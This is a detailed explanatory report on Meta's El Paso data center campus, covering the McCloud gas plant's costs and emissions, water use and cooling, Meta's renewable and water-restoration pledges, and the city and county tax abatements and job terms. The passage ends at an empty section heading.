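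ERock makes roughly this argument. EnergyCapitalHTX quotes ERock's Carrington as saying that El Paso Electric gains "a flexible, low-cost, low-emissions grid asset". Small generators can start quickly, which helps a grid with a lot of solar power when the sun sets. The city's evidence contradicts the "low-cost" claim, at least for construction costs, but a plant that runs only a few hours a day can be useful even if it burns more fuel.

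Other customers would fare worse if Meta left, because the system would still have McCloud and any plants built for the rest of the campus, but much less demand. At an 8% return, $441 million of unrecovered cost for McCloud would add about $57 million to customers' bills in the first year. El Paso Electric asked for an $85 million yearly increase in its last general rate case. Split equally among the nearly 700,000 business and household customers counted by the city, the McCloud charge would be about $80 each that year.

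If the December condition still applies after McCloud joins the grid, it should prevent the utility from charging other customers for the plant in this way. "All costs" could include the full construction cost, or only the costs that arise while the plant serves Meta alone. Rhodes pointed out that regulators must still allocate maintenance, operating costs and depreciation once a plant serves everyone. The McCloud rate case will have to apply the condition by setting charges, an end date and a payment if Meta leaves early.

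The value of the promise also depends on which company makes it. The commission regulates El Paso Electric, whose customer is Wurldwide. A promise from Wurldwide is backed only by Wurldwide's assets unless Meta guarantees it. The venture could also take over Wurldwide along with the land and buildings, as Hyperion's venture did with the electricity customer there. A guarantee from Meta covering McCloud's full unrecovered cost would solve most of the problem.

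If Meta didn't pay for McCloud, the cost would probably fall on El Paso Electric's Texas customers more than on those in New Mexico. The utility also serves southern New Mexico and normally divides the cost of shared plants between the two states, but New Mexico's regulator decides what customers there pay. The regulator rejected Newman 6 in 2020, and El Paso Electric built that plant for its Texas customers alone. New Mexico law also requires utilities to phase out carbon-emitting power by 2045, which makes approval of a new gas plant difficult.

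### Rules still under negotiation

Several other cases will affect what Meta pays. In the 2025 settlement, El Paso Electric promised to propose a permanent rate for customers with a peak above 40 MW and a load factor of at least 85%, with financial protections for other customers. The council suspended that proposal in April for further study, according to the City of El Paso's *City Council Authorizes Action on Multiple El Paso Electric Filings* (2026). This rate could matter more than McCloud in the long run because it may apply to the campus after the five-year rate expires.

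El Paso Electric has also asked to amend the five-year rate itself, as the settlement required after its latest general rate case. The city will check whether the new version shifts costs to other customers, according to the City of El Paso's *City Council Authorizes Intervention in El Paso Electric Economic Development Rate Case* (2026).

State policy has moved in the same direction, but mainly for ERCOT. On June 10, Governor Greg Abbott directed regulators to protect household customers from the cost of serving large data centers. The City of El Paso asked the commission to apply the same principles to utilities outside ERCOT (*City Urges State to Extend Data Center Ratepayer Protections to El Paso*, 2026). Without that change, El Paso's customers would have to win protections case by case, while other Texans might get them through a general rule.

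Tech companies have backed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House initiative under which they agree to pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers need. Argus Media found that the McCloud plan fits the pledge during the bridge period. Customers cannot enforce the pledge, so the commission's conditions and the contracts matter more.

### Emissions and local air quality

McCloud also needs approval from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which sets limits on air pollution. The state paused environmental permits for data centers during an audit that began in August 2026, and Associated Press' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the state resumed issuing them in November. The pause could have delayed McCloud's air permit, depending on how the state classified McCloud, even while the electricity case continued.

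The plant's carbon dioxide emissions will depend on how much electricity it generates. Small gas engines typically burn about 10 million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour, which releases about 0.53 metric tons of carbon dioxide. The table applies that rate to two cases.

| | Electricity, million MWh a year | Carbon dioxide, million metric tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Region 2 peaks at 220 MW and averages 90% of that | 1.7 | 0.9 |
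| All 813 generators run all year | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The lower figure is more realistic for the first year or two, because the plant has many spare generators. The lower figure equals the yearly emissions of about 200,000 average American cars. The higher figure is the most McCloud would emit, but the whole campus could emit more. Supplying a full gigawatt of demand from efficient gas plants, at 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, would produce about 3.2 million tons a year. These estimates leave out methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines, or passes through the engines unburned.

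El Paso and New Mexico both had plans to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje (2026), in *Data centers in Texas and New Mexico may upend climate goals*, found that neither plan accounted for three new data centers in the region, including Project Jupiter, a larger campus across the state line in New Mexico. A plan that assumes gradual growth in electricity use can quickly become outdated when a single customer adds a gigawatt.

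The generators will also emit nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. California's certification standard for small generators, one of the strictest in the country, allows 0.07 pounds of nitrogen oxides and 0.10 pounds of carbon monoxide per megawatt-hour. If McCloud met that standard, it would emit about 60 US tons of nitrogen oxides and 90 tons of carbon monoxide a year while serving 220 MW. At full output, those amounts would rise to about 110 and 160 tons. Engines with weaker or poorly maintained catalytic converters could emit several times as much. These figures are estimates, and the state permit sets the legal limits.

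Nitrogen oxides matter most in El Paso because they react in sunlight to form ozone, which irritates the lungs. The city lies in a mountain valley and shares its air with Ciudad Juárez in Mexico and Sunland Park in New Mexico. Sunland Park fails the federal ozone standard. The Environmental Protection Agency added El Paso County to the same failing area in 2021, but a federal court overturned that decision in 2023. The federal government has also long designated the city of El Paso as failing the standard for coarse dust, though gas engines contribute little to it.

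The court's decision makes the plant easier to permit. In an area that fails the ozone standard, a large new source of nitrogen oxides must secure equal or greater cuts elsewhere in the area. For areas in the mildest category of violation, this rule applies at 100 tons a year, which McCloud could exceed at full output even with very clean engines. In El Paso County, the plant does not have to offset its emissions, although wind can carry them beyond the county.

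### Meta's renewable energy promise

According to Argus Media, local organizations and lawmakers opposed to the project say Meta earlier indicated that the campus would run on renewable energy. City Representative Chris Canales, who voted for the project in 2023, said in January 2026 that he did not think gas was what Meta had originally described. He did not consider the change a huge issue but wanted Meta to keep its commitments.

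El Paso Electric told Inside Climate News (*Meta Wants Data Center in Sunny El Paso*) that Meta had requested gas as the fastest option and had said it would match the data center's electricity use with 100% clean and renewable energy. Meta has since said it will match all of that use by paying to develop renewable generation elsewhere. Neither company answered the outlet's questions about how the matching would work.

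Matching usually means that a company buys as much renewable electricity in a year as the total electricity it uses, wherever and whenever the wind or solar farm produces it. This differs from running on renewable power. Suppose Region 2 uses a steady 198 MW, or 4,752 megawatt-hours a day, and Meta pays for a solar farm that produces the same amount each day in ten hours of sunlight. The farm's output would match Region 2's daily use, but the farm would produce nothing during the other 14 hours.

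| | Daytime, 10 hours | Night, 14 hours | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center's use, MWh | 1,980 | 2,772 | 4,752 |
| Solar production, MWh | 4,752 | 0 | 4,752 |
| Use covered at the same time, MWh | 1,980 | 0 | 1,980 |

Solar generation matches 100% of Meta's electricity use when totaled over a day or a year, but it covers only 42% when matched hour by hour, so other sources must supply the remaining 58%. To run on solar power around the clock, the data center would need large batteries and extra panels for cloudy days.

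Region 2 will not get even the 42% during the bridge period. McCloud is not connected to the grid, so a solar farm elsewhere cannot send power to it. The generators will burn the same amount of gas whether or not Meta buys renewable energy.

The purchases can still reduce emissions elsewhere. If Meta paid for a new solar farm that generated 1.7 million megawatt-hours a year and displaced efficient gas plants, the farm would avoid roughly 0.7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, compared with the 0.9 million tons that McCloud would emit. The benefit would be larger if the farm displaced coal, and close to zero if somebody would have built it anyway. Meta's promise to pay for development is therefore better than buying certificates from an existing farm, but it does nothing for air quality in El Paso, because reducing pollution elsewhere does not remove nitrogen oxides from the valley.

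Region 1 has a better option because it will use the utility's grid. Under the special rate, a data center can buy renewable power through El Paso Electric and subtract it from its own use in each 15-minute interval. Any surplus goes to the utility and cannot offset electricity used later. Meta would pay a lower demand charge, $7.80 per kilowatt in summer instead of $13.42, plus a small transmission fee. With this option, Meta's claim to run part of the campus on renewable power would be much stronger than with annual matching.

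El Paso Electric has also applied to build solar and battery projects of its own, Copperhead and Black Mountain, which include a 200 MW solar plant. That plant would average about 60 MW over the year, less than a tenth of what the full campus is likely to use. If McCloud joins the grid in 2032, new solar farms could let it run less often. How much less will depend largely on what El Paso Electric builds to supply the last 414 MW of the campus.

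## Water use and supply

The campus will need water mainly to cool its servers in hot weather. El Paso Water, the city's utility, expects it to use an average of about 480,000 gallons a day, according to its *Meta Water Service Questions and Answers*. The utility's contract with Meta allows up to 2.5 million gallons in a single day. Much of the local argument comes from comparing the two figures.

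### Where El Paso gets its water

El Paso Water draws on the Rio Grande, the Hueco Bolson and Mesilla Bolson aquifers, and treated wastewater. The city used roughly 105 million gallons a day in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune's *Toilet to tap* (2025).

The Rio Grande is the least dependable source. In early July 2026, the National Weather Service (2026) put Elephant Butte, the New Mexico reservoir that stores the river's water, at 3.7% of capacity. El Paso Water's *2026 Drought Resolution* (2026) forecast a drop to 1.5% by the end of the irrigation season and a very small river allocation for 2027. The utility will have to pump more groundwater to meet peak summer demand. Its board had adopted similar resolutions in nine of the previous 14 years.

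The utility has spent heavily to depend less on the river. It planned to expand its desalination plant, which treats salty groundwater, from 27.5 million to 33.5 million gallons a day in 2026, according to El Paso Water's *Building a Reliable Water Future for El Paso*. It is also building the Pure Water Center, which will purify wastewater and send up to 10 million gallons a day directly into the drinking water supply. El Paso Water's *Annual Comprehensive Financial Report* (2026) puts the center's cost at $331 million and its completion in 2029.

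Future water supplies will cost more. El Paso Matters (2025) reported that desalinated water costs about $500 an acre-foot (325,851 gallons) and that water from Dell City, 80 miles to the east, would cost up to $1,300. In July 2026, El Paso Water (2026) estimated it would pay $5.2 million a year for 1.1 billion gallons of drinking water recovered from the desalination plant's waste brine, or about $1,540 an acre-foot. A customer that uses a small share of the city's water can therefore still make the city need an expensive new source sooner.

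### What the water agreement allows

Meta and El Paso Water signed the water agreement in December 2023. The contract is not public, according to *From the Signed Agreements*, a summary of the project's contracts by Celaya Solutions, a local critic. The City of El Paso's *Data Centers* page gives the contract's main limits. The yearly column below shows the permitted daily average multiplied by 365.

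| Stage | Permitted average, gallons a day | Permitted maximum, gallons a day | Average over a year, million gallons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier I | 100,000 | 300,000 | 36.5 |
| Tier II | 750,000 | 1,000,000 | 273.8 |
| Tier III | 1,500,000 | 2,500,000 | 547.5 |

El Paso Water says its meters and controls physically limit deliveries to the contract maximum of 2.5 million gallons a day. That protects the system on any one day, but it doesn't stop Meta from taking the maximum every day. To hold Meta to the lower average, the utility would have to track Meta's use and have some remedy if the company exceeded that average. Neither side has described a remedy.

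The agreement covers drinking water, according to *Meta to build $1.5 billion data center in Northeast El Paso* (Mendoza-Moyers, 2025). Meta uses treated wastewater only for construction. Yet El Paso Water told the federal Bureau of Reclamation that its Fred Hervey plant, also in Northeast El Paso, can treat 12 million gallons of wastewater a day. Reclaimed water is harder to use for cooling because it usually contains more salt. Switching to it would also save less water than it seems, because the utility uses surplus water from the plant to refill the Hueco Bolson, according to El Paso Water's *Bureau of Reclamation grants ease path to future*.

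### How the cooling works

In a June 9 letter to the city council, Meta (2026) described a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that recirculates the same water and uses no new water for most of the year. Meta has not published the detailed design. Systems of this kind usually work as follows:

1. Liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and absorbs their heat.
2. Pumps carry the warm liquid to a heat exchanger, which often passes the heat to a second loop leading outdoors.
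3. Outdoors, fans blow air across coils that contain the liquid. The air carries the heat away and the cooled liquid returns to the building. Nothing evaporates, so the loop needs only an occasional top-up.
4. On the hottest days, the outside air is too warm to cool the liquid enough. The system then evaporates fresh water to chill the air or the coils, and the operator has to replace what escapes as vapor.

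Evaporation leaves salts behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and replace it with fresh water. El Paso Water expects Meta to discharge industrial wastewater and will require a permit for it. The utility can treat and reuse that wastewater, but it can't recover the water that evaporates. Meta could also cool the liquid with electric chillers on hot days, which would save water but use more power when air conditioning is straining the grid.

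The contract's water limit all but rules out cooling the campus mainly by evaporation. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.55 kilowatt-hours of heat. A campus drawing a full gigawatt gives off 24 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so removing it all by evaporation would take about 9.4 million gallons a day. The contract allows 2.5 million gallons a day, enough to remove only about a quarter of the heat, and the rest would have to go directly into the air.

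At 220 MW, Meta's original electricity request, evaporation alone would have used about 2.1 million gallons of water a day. The 2023 limit was therefore loose for the campus Meta first planned, but it is much tighter for the one Meta is building. According to El Paso Water's *EPWater Discusses Water Service to Meta*, the contract made Meta change its design, which is plausible given these figures.

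### Average days, hot days and the permitted maximum

The daily average of 480,000 gallons comes from an independent consultant who studied Meta's planned operations and the local climate. It spreads a year's use evenly over 365 days, although Meta expects to use no cooling water on more than half of them. The table spreads the same yearly total, 175 million gallons, over only the days when the cooling system uses water. The table leaves out small year-round uses such as toilets and sinks.

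| Days of water cooling in a year | Average use on those days, gallons |
|---|---|
| 182 | 960,000 |
| 120 | 1,460,000 |
| 90 | 1,950,000 |

On a typical hot day, the campus would therefore use at least twice its published average, and these days come in summer, when the rest of the city also uses the most water. Even 1.95 million gallons is less than 2% of the city's average daily use, so the campus is unlikely to strain the whole system. But the local pipes and pumps must handle the demand on hot days, and the yearly average is a poor guide to that demand.

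John Balliew, who runs El Paso Water, told the council in July that Meta would reach its permitted maximum water use only at 117°F, a temperature El Paso has never recorded (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso Water reassures public on Meta data center's water usage*).

The next table compares the campus with the city using two citywide totals. El Paso Water budgets for 35 billion gallons of billed water a year, while Mendoza-Moyers gives about 40 billion gallons supplied. Leaks and unbilled uses probably explain much of the difference. The household column uses the city's average of 202 gallons a day.

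| Campus use | Million gallons a year | Share of water billed | Share of water supplied | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average | 175 | 0.50% | 0.44% | 2,400 |
| Permitted average | 548 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 7,400 |
| Permitted maximum, every day | 913 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 12,400 |

El Paso Water's claim of "less than one-half of one percent" is correct as a share of water supplied and borderline as a share of water billed. The last row is hypothetical because using the maximum every day would exceed the limit on average use.

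Meta's data center in Los Lunas, New Mexico, has used an average of 213.4 acre-feet of water a year, or about 190,000 gallons a day, according to *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026), a presentation by a lawyer for the state's water agency. The El Paso estimate is two and a half times that. The comparison makes an average in the hundreds of thousands of gallons a day believable, but it does not test the El Paso design, because the two sites may differ greatly in power use and cooling equipment.

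### Whether the figures grew with the campus

The limits did not change when Meta enlarged the project to one gigawatt. El Paso Water says the limits apply no matter how many phases Meta adds. Meta said it was working with the utility to keep the full campus within its existing water and wastewater agreements, according to VirtualBx, a construction news site.

The expected average water use may have changed. KISS El Paso, a local radio station, earlier cited a utility estimate of 400,000 gallons a day, a sixth below the July figure. El Paso Water has not explained the difference, which could reflect the larger campus, a better study or rounding.

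The utility also has not published how much computing capacity the consultant assumed. The July estimate came months after Meta announced the expansion, so it probably covers the full gigawatt. If it covered only the 440 MW that El Paso Electric forecast for 2027, the same design at full size would use about 1.1 million gallons a day, which is within the permitted average but more than double the July estimate.

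### Price, pipes and drought

Meta will pay the "very large water user" rate, which applies to about a dozen customers, and El Paso Water says the company will get no discount. The utility's 2026–27 budget includes $205.7 million of water revenue, an average of $5.88 per thousand gallons billed. At that price, Meta's expected use would cost about $1 million a year, although its actual rate may differ. Rent for the buildings is an estimated $1.6 billion a year, so the price of water gives Meta almost no reason to save it, and the contract limits matter far more.

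El Paso Water built much of the Northeast's network of tanks, pumps and pipelines more than a decade ago, before it knew Meta would come. It says the money came from developers' impact fees and other capital funds, "not solely" from existing customers, which implies that they paid part of it. Meta says it pays the full cost of its service. Celaya Solutions contends that the city waived all impact fees for the project. If that waiver includes water fees, Meta may contribute little to the cost of the older network. But the utility's own board sets water fees, so the city's waiver may not cover them.

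In a drought, Meta must follow the same restrictions and emergency measures as everyone else. El Paso already limits yard watering to certain days, but a rule like that would barely affect a data center's cooling system. A limit written for large industrial users would have more effect, and Meta's water conservation plan could include one. El Paso Water requires the plan but had not received it by July 2026.

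### Water used to generate electricity

Neither Meta nor El Paso Electric has published a figure for water use at McCloud, the gas plant beside the campus. Gas engines like McCloud's usually have sealed radiators, like a truck's, so the plant probably uses little water.

Generating the grid power for the first 220 MW could consume more water than the campus uses directly. A gas plant that makes steam and uses cooling towers typically consumes around 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. If such plants supplied all 1.7 million megawatt-hours a year, they would consume roughly 350 million gallons, twice the campus's expected direct use. Actual consumption is probably lower because El Paso Electric also has solar farms and turbines that need little water. Some plants can also use reclaimed water, which would reduce demand on the drinking supply.

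Figures for El Paso Electric's total water use are of limited help because they conflict. Mendoza-Moyers reports that the company used 19 million gallons a day from El Paso Water, more than any other customer. But El Paso Water says all its very large users together account for about 3% of demand, or roughly 3 million gallons a day. The larger figure may include reclaimed water or be wrong.

### Meta's restoration pledge

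Meta has promised to restore twice as much water to local watersheds as the campus consumes. Its June letter lists four projects in the Rio Grande basin. Two of them serve colonias, settlements near the border that often lack basic services.

| Project | Meta's partners | Claimed benefit, million gallons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation sensors on up to 2,346 acres of cotton, alfalfa and corn near El Paso | Arable | 105.1 |
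| More efficient irrigation for 160 acres of pecans in New Mexico and Texas | N-Drip, Bonneville Environmental Foundation | 71.4 |
| First running water for 28 homesites in Tierra de Oro | DigDeep, El Paso County, El Paso Water | 0.97 |
| Running water for other colonias | DigDeep, Lower Valley Water District | 0.43 |
| Total | | 177.9 |

If the campus consumed all of its expected 175 million gallons, Meta would need to restore 350 million. The four projects would restore about half of that. If the campus consumed the permitted average, they would cover 16% of the pledge. Meta has time to add projects before the campus opens, but it expects the benefits of the current four to last ten years, and it could lease the campus for 20.

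The volumes counted for the colonia projects appear to be water that people will use rather than water that stays in the basin. The Tierra de Oro figure works out to 95 gallons a day per homesite, about what a modest household would use. Running water will greatly improve these families' lives, and Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025) reports that more than 100 homes will benefit, but supplying it does not replace the water the campus evaporates.

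Nearly all of the claimed volume comes from farms. Meta expects the sensors to reduce withdrawals. But when a farmer floods a field, some of the water soaks back into the ground or drains to the river, where others can use it, so cutting withdrawals by 100 gallons may save the basin much less than 100 gallons. For the pecan orchards, Meta claims a cut in consumption, which is a better measure because it counts only water that would otherwise be lost.

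The claimed pecan saving is about 16 inches of water per acre each year, which is large for the area involved. The National Weather Service (2026) reports that farms were allotted only four inches of river water per acre in 2026, so in a year like that most of the saving would have to come from wells.

Groundwater savings could help El Paso if the farmers' wells tap the aquifers the city uses and the farmers leave the saved water in the ground. Saved river water is less certain to reach the city. El Paso Water gets its river water through contracts with an irrigation district and other agencies, and a farmer who needs less water for one field may use the savings on another. The pledge could therefore benefit the basin without giving the utility any more water in a dry summer.

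Meta says an independent party verifies the water data in its annual reports, but it does not name a verifier for the El Paso projects in its letter, and the projects' volumes are still forecasts. El Paso Water treats the projects as separate from the service agreement, so the utility has no evident way to enforce the pledge.

### What residents and officials dispute

Balliew argued in July that nobody would complain if a golf course or housing development used as much water. The utility's 2006 plan for the area allowed for 2.3 million gallons a day with ordinary housing, or 3.7 million with denser housing and businesses. Meta's maximum falls between the two. But if families who might have lived there settle elsewhere in El Paso, the utility will have to supply both them and the data center.

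Councilman Josh Acevedo replied that current demand may not account for climate change and continued drought, and that Meta can enlarge the project with "almost zero oversight by the city". The fixed limits on water use partly address his concerns, but Meta could still triple its expected average use without asking the utility for more.

Another objection is that comparing Meta's water use with the city's total makes it look small. In a public comment, Celaya compares it instead with the region's spare supply, which he puts at 8.71 million gallons a day. Meta's expected average use would take 5.5% of that supply, and its permitted average would take 17%. Spare supply is the better measure of whether a new customer would make the next costly project necessary sooner, but Celaya's figure needs confirmation from the utility, and drought could change it quickly.

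In May, US Representative Veronica Escobar (2026) asked the utility's board for stronger protections. The table compares her main requests with the terms El Paso Water and Meta have described.

| Escobar's request | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require closed-loop cooling by contract | Meta plans it; the published terms limit volume, not technology |
| Report water use publicly in real time | Meta promises annual figures |
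| Put residents and existing businesses first in a drought | The same restrictions apply to all customers |
| Create a separate rate for data centers | Meta pays the existing rate for very large users |

El Paso Water says state law requires it to serve any customer in its area if it has the capacity, and to treat similar customers alike. That limits what it can demand of Meta alone, though a rule for all very large users might avoid the problem.

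El Paso Water also says Texas law bars it from disclosing an individual customer's water use, but Mendoza-Moyers found El Paso Electric's consumption in the water utility's financial report. Utilities often list their ten largest customers in such reports, and El Paso Water expects Meta to rank about 11th.

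## Tax incentives, jobs and local opposition

The city of El Paso and El Paso County attracted Meta by agreeing to give up 80% of their property taxes on each phase of the campus for 25 years. They approved the incentives in December 2023, when Meta planned to spend $800 million on a first phase. The city's agreements also cover the $14 billion campus that Meta is building now. In June 2026, the city council voted 5–3 against trying to end the agreements.

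### What the city and county agreed to

A Texas city must put a site in a "reinvestment zone" before it can abate taxes there, and El Paso's council did so on November 21, 2023. The subsidy tracker Good Jobs First dates the county's agreement to a December 4 meeting. The council rezoned the site on December 5, the same date as the city's contracts.

The City of El Paso's public hearing notice listed the applicant as Wurldwide LLC, Meta's subsidiary. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta behind 1000 acre campus proposal in El Paso, Texas* reported that Meta's role became public at a council meeting the same week, so residents had little time to respond to the company by name. Wurldwide agreed to pay about $8.5 million for 1,039 acres of city land, roughly $8,200 an acre, and became the owner in 2024.

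The city's tax relief comes in two contracts, the City of El Paso's *Tax Abatement Agreement* and the City of El Paso's *380 Economic Development Program Agreement*, which takes its name from a chapter of Texas law on local grants. Together they work as follows:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10 of each phase | The city does not collect 80% of its property tax |
| Years 11 to 25 of each phase | The owner pays the full tax and the city pays back 80% |
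| Number of phases | Up to five, each with its own 25 years |
| Length of the contracts | 35 years, until about the end of 2058 |
| Required investment | $800 million for each phase |
| Required jobs | 50 full-time jobs for all phases together |

The contracts provide 25 years of tax relief for each phase within an overall limit of 35 years, so any phase whose relief starts by 2033 can receive all 25. The City of El Paso's website instead lists 15 years for the first phase, while Mendoza-Moyers reports 35 years.

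If Wurldwide misses the $800 million target, the city can end both agreements and recover the taxes it abated. Meta has effectively met the target already, because the $2.3 billion of property going into the venture far exceeds it. Meta only has to open a building by the deadline, seven years after foundation work began.

Meta's tax relief falls by eight percentage points for each job below the target of 50, so 45 jobs would reduce it from 80% to 40%, and 40 or fewer would eliminate it for that year. However, Meta does not have to meet the target until four years after the construction deadline. If foundation work began in late 2025, the requirement takes effect in late 2036. Relief that began in 2029 would already have run for eight years, and the city could not recover any of it for lack of jobs.

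The city also waived its permit, inspection and development fees. Wurldwide still owes water and wastewater impact fees if the council has adopted them and they apply citywide. That weakens Celaya Solutions' claim that the city waived every impact fee, although a fee that applies only in certain growth areas might not count as citywide.

Wurldwide must rebuild about 1.4 miles of Stan Roberts Sr. Avenue, next to the site. The city will reimburse up to $7.5 million of the cost, or up to $9 million if the work exceeds its estimate. Mendoza-Moyers puts the city's road contribution at $12.5 million, which matches the $7.5 million plus the $5 million the city lists for a nearby highway intersection. But the city describes the $5 million as funding from the project, and Meta claims more than $10 million of road investment as its own. Meta and the city are probably both counting some of the same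 money, because Wurldwide pays for the avenue first and the city reimburses it later.

### The larger campus and its servers

The contracts set no upper limit on investment, so Meta did not need a new city vote on the tax relief when it raised its plans from $800 million to more than $10 billion. It can claim a further phase by spending another $800 million. Five phases would require $4 billion, less than a third of the venture's budget. The number of jobs stays at 50 however large the campus becomes. Extra land within half a mile can also qualify if Meta buys it.

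The tax relief covers servers and any other taxable equipment on the site that was not in the city before the agreement. A later phase can consist of equipment alone. Replacement servers also qualify, but anything Meta adds after its last phase begins gets relief only for the remaining years of that phase. Texas taxes business equipment every year on its appraised value, and the servers could cost about $40 billion, almost three times as much as the buildings.

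The county's agreement also offers 80% tax relief on up to five phases, according to Good Jobs First, but its status is less clear. In February 2026, county commissioners postponed an amendment to an agreement with Wurldwide while staff gathered more information. Hoodline's *El Paso County slams brakes on Meta's massive data hub deal* (2026) reports that the county gave no new date and had not explained exactly what the amendment would change.

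### How the sale to the venture affects the relief

The incentive contracts did not require Meta to get the city's consent to transfer the campus to the venture. They expressly allow a sale and leaseback, and Wurldwide keeps its tax relief as long as it or an affiliate remains a tenant. Wurldwide can also assign the relief to a new owner or tenant by giving written notice. The land sale contract and the county's agreement may contain separate restrictions.

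Meta will probably still receive most of the tax benefit. As the likely owner of the servers, it gains directly from lower taxes on them. Commercial tenants on this scale usually pay the buildings' property tax on top of their rent. If Meta's lease works that way, Meta also benefits from the relief on the buildings. If the rent is a fixed sum that includes taxes, some of that relief would go to BlackRock's funds, as majority owners.

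The later grants need more careful drafting because the city repays 80% of taxes paid "by or on behalf of" Wurldwide or an affiliate, and a venture in which Meta holds 20% may not count as an affiliate. The companies could solve this by assigning the contract to the venture or having Wurldwide pay the tax.

The tax relief also adds to what the campus would be worth without Meta, because a new occupant could inherit it. If the relief on the buildings were $70 million a year and had 17 years left at the end of 2036, it would be worth about $640 million to a buyer at a discount rate of 8%. In a weak market, that added value would reduce Meta's payment under its guarantee of the buildings' value. But if the campus stood empty after the job requirement took effect, the relief would stop until someone employed enough people there.

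### A worked example of the tax

City and county tax rates change every year. The table shows one year's tax, in millions of dollars, on three taxable values at assumed rates of 0.80% for the city and 0.45% for the county, which are close to recent rates.

| | $1 billion | $7 billion | $27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full city tax | 8.0 | 56.0 | 216.0 |
| City tax forgone | 6.4 | 44.8 | 172.8 |
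| City tax still paid | 1.6 | 11.2 | 43.2 |
| Full county tax | 4.5 | 31.5 | 121.5 |
| County tax forgone | 3.6 | 25.2 | 97.2 |
| County tax still paid | 0.9 | 6.3 | 24.3 |
| Total forgone | 10.0 | 70.0 | 270.0 |
| Total still paid | 2.5 | 17.5 | 67.5 |

The $7 billion case values the $14 billion of buildings and long-lived equipment at half their cost. The $27 billion case adds $40 billion of servers, also at half their cost, and assumes that Meta keeps replacing them. Either value could be too high, because servers lose value quickly and Meta kept its right to contest the appraisals. If the values held for 25 years, the city and county would forgo $1.75 billion in tax revenue in the first case and $6.75 billion in the second.

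Wurldwide still owes the full tax to the school district, the community college and the public hospital, unless they have granted their own relief. The school district will gain less than it collects, because Texas generally reduces a district's state aid as its tax base grows.

### The official estimates

The city values the incentive at much less, about $110 million for the first phase and up to $550 million for all five. Good Jobs First gives the same total per phase, with about $73 million from the city and $36 million from the county, but its estimate is not an independent check because it draws on the public agreements and press coverage.

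At the rates above, the estimate of $550 million over 25 years implies an average taxable value of $2.2 billion, less than a sixth of the cost of the buildings alone. The estimate is very likely based on the original plan for phases of about $800 million each, since the city's website still describes a $1.5 billion project.

The revenue estimate is also hard to reconcile with the incentive. The city expects net collections of $83.4 million from each phase. If its 80% relief is worth $73 million, the remaining 20% of its property tax comes to $18 million, which leaves $65 million unexplained. Sales tax on construction materials may account for some of it, or the city may have used a much higher property value for its revenue estimate. If the $83.4 million were all property tax, the 80% relief would be worth $334 million per phase.

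The city's projections for other public bodies make the first explanation more likely. In an April 2026 briefing, the City of El Paso (2026) projected that it would receive more than $400 million over 25 years and that other local taxing bodies would receive more than $1 billion. If those bodies' tax rates add up to roughly 1.5%, $1 billion over 25 years implies an average taxable value of about $2.7 billion, close to the value behind the relief estimate.

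The city says its revenue from a single phase would equal $14 to $15 a year per household, enough in total to pay for 24 to 27 police officers. Five phases would bring in about $72 per household a year.

A larger campus would increase both the relief and the revenue. At $27 billion of taxable value, the city would collect about $1.1 billion after the relief over 25 years. City Representative Chris Canales told the council in May that city revenue could pass $1 billion, according to KVIA's *El Paso City Council considers policy to stop recruiting hyperscale data centers* (2026).

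Texas also exempts qualifying data centers from state sales tax. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the exemption would cost the state at least $1.3 billion this year. If the El Paso campus qualifies, the exemption would save Meta $2.5 billion on $40 billion of servers, at the state rate of 6.25%. Meta could claim it again on replacement servers for as long as the exemption applied.

### Jobs and the cost of each one

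The construction workforce stood at over 2,300 in July and should peak above 4,000. Meta expects the finished campus to support 300 permanent jobs, including electricians, server technicians, engineers and security staff.

The city's tax relief requires only 50 of those permanent jobs. In its June letter to the council, Meta described its job commitments as part of binding agreements, but the other 250 jobs are not. A qualifying job must pay at least the area's median wage, with a floor of $16.43 an hour, or about $34,000 a year. Contractors' employees appear to qualify, and remote workers count if they live in the county or within 50 miles of the site.

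The table divides four estimates of the city and county tax relief over 25 years by the number of permanent jobs.

| Estimate of the relief | Cost per job, 50 jobs | Cost per job, 300 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| $110 million, official, first phase | $2.2 million | $370,000 |
| $550 million, official, five phases | $11 million | $1.8 million |
| $1.75 billion, buildings only | $35 million | $5.8 million |
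| $6.75 billion, buildings and servers | $135 million | $22.5 million |

The official total works out to about $73,000 a year for each of 300 jobs, more than twice the lowest wage the contract allows. At that amount per job, permanent jobs alone cannot justify the incentive. These figures do not measure the net cost to the public, because they leave out construction work and the taxes Meta will still pay.

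El Paso's job requirement is high by Texas standards. In *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, Cobler and Keemahill (2026) found 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers that guaranteed a total of 465 jobs, or about 14 per data center. Roughly half the agreements had no job requirement.

There are far more construction jobs, but most will end when the buildings are finished. The city's contracts do not require local hiring. Wurldwide only "intends" to make reasonable efforts to spend some of the construction budget with El Paso companies, and failing to do so is not a breach. Meta reports working with more than 130 local companies and suppliers. It also points to Faith Technologies, an electrical contractor that is investing about $80 million in El Paso to make prefabricated parts for this and other projects, with over 200 jobs.

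### Training and schools

Meta gave El Paso public schools $500,000 for practical training in science, engineering and the skilled trades. The donation is the clearest local contribution, though it equals about a month of the city's tax relief on $1 billion of property. Meta also plans free digital training for local small businesses and visits from Be Pro Be Proud, a mobile workshop that introduces students to skilled trades.

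Meta is working with Workforce Solutions Borderplex, the regional employment agency, to help El Paso-area residents enter America's Workforce Academy. The academy offers free training and guarantees graduates a job with a contractor at one of Meta's data centers, which may be in another state.

BlackRock's Future Builders is a national program with no announced number of places for El Paso. In July, Meta and BlackRock announced that the program would train more than 12,000 electricians over three years for nearly $30 million, or about $2,500 each. That is too little to fund a full apprenticeship, so employers or other training providers probably cover part of the cost.

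### The campaign to end the agreements

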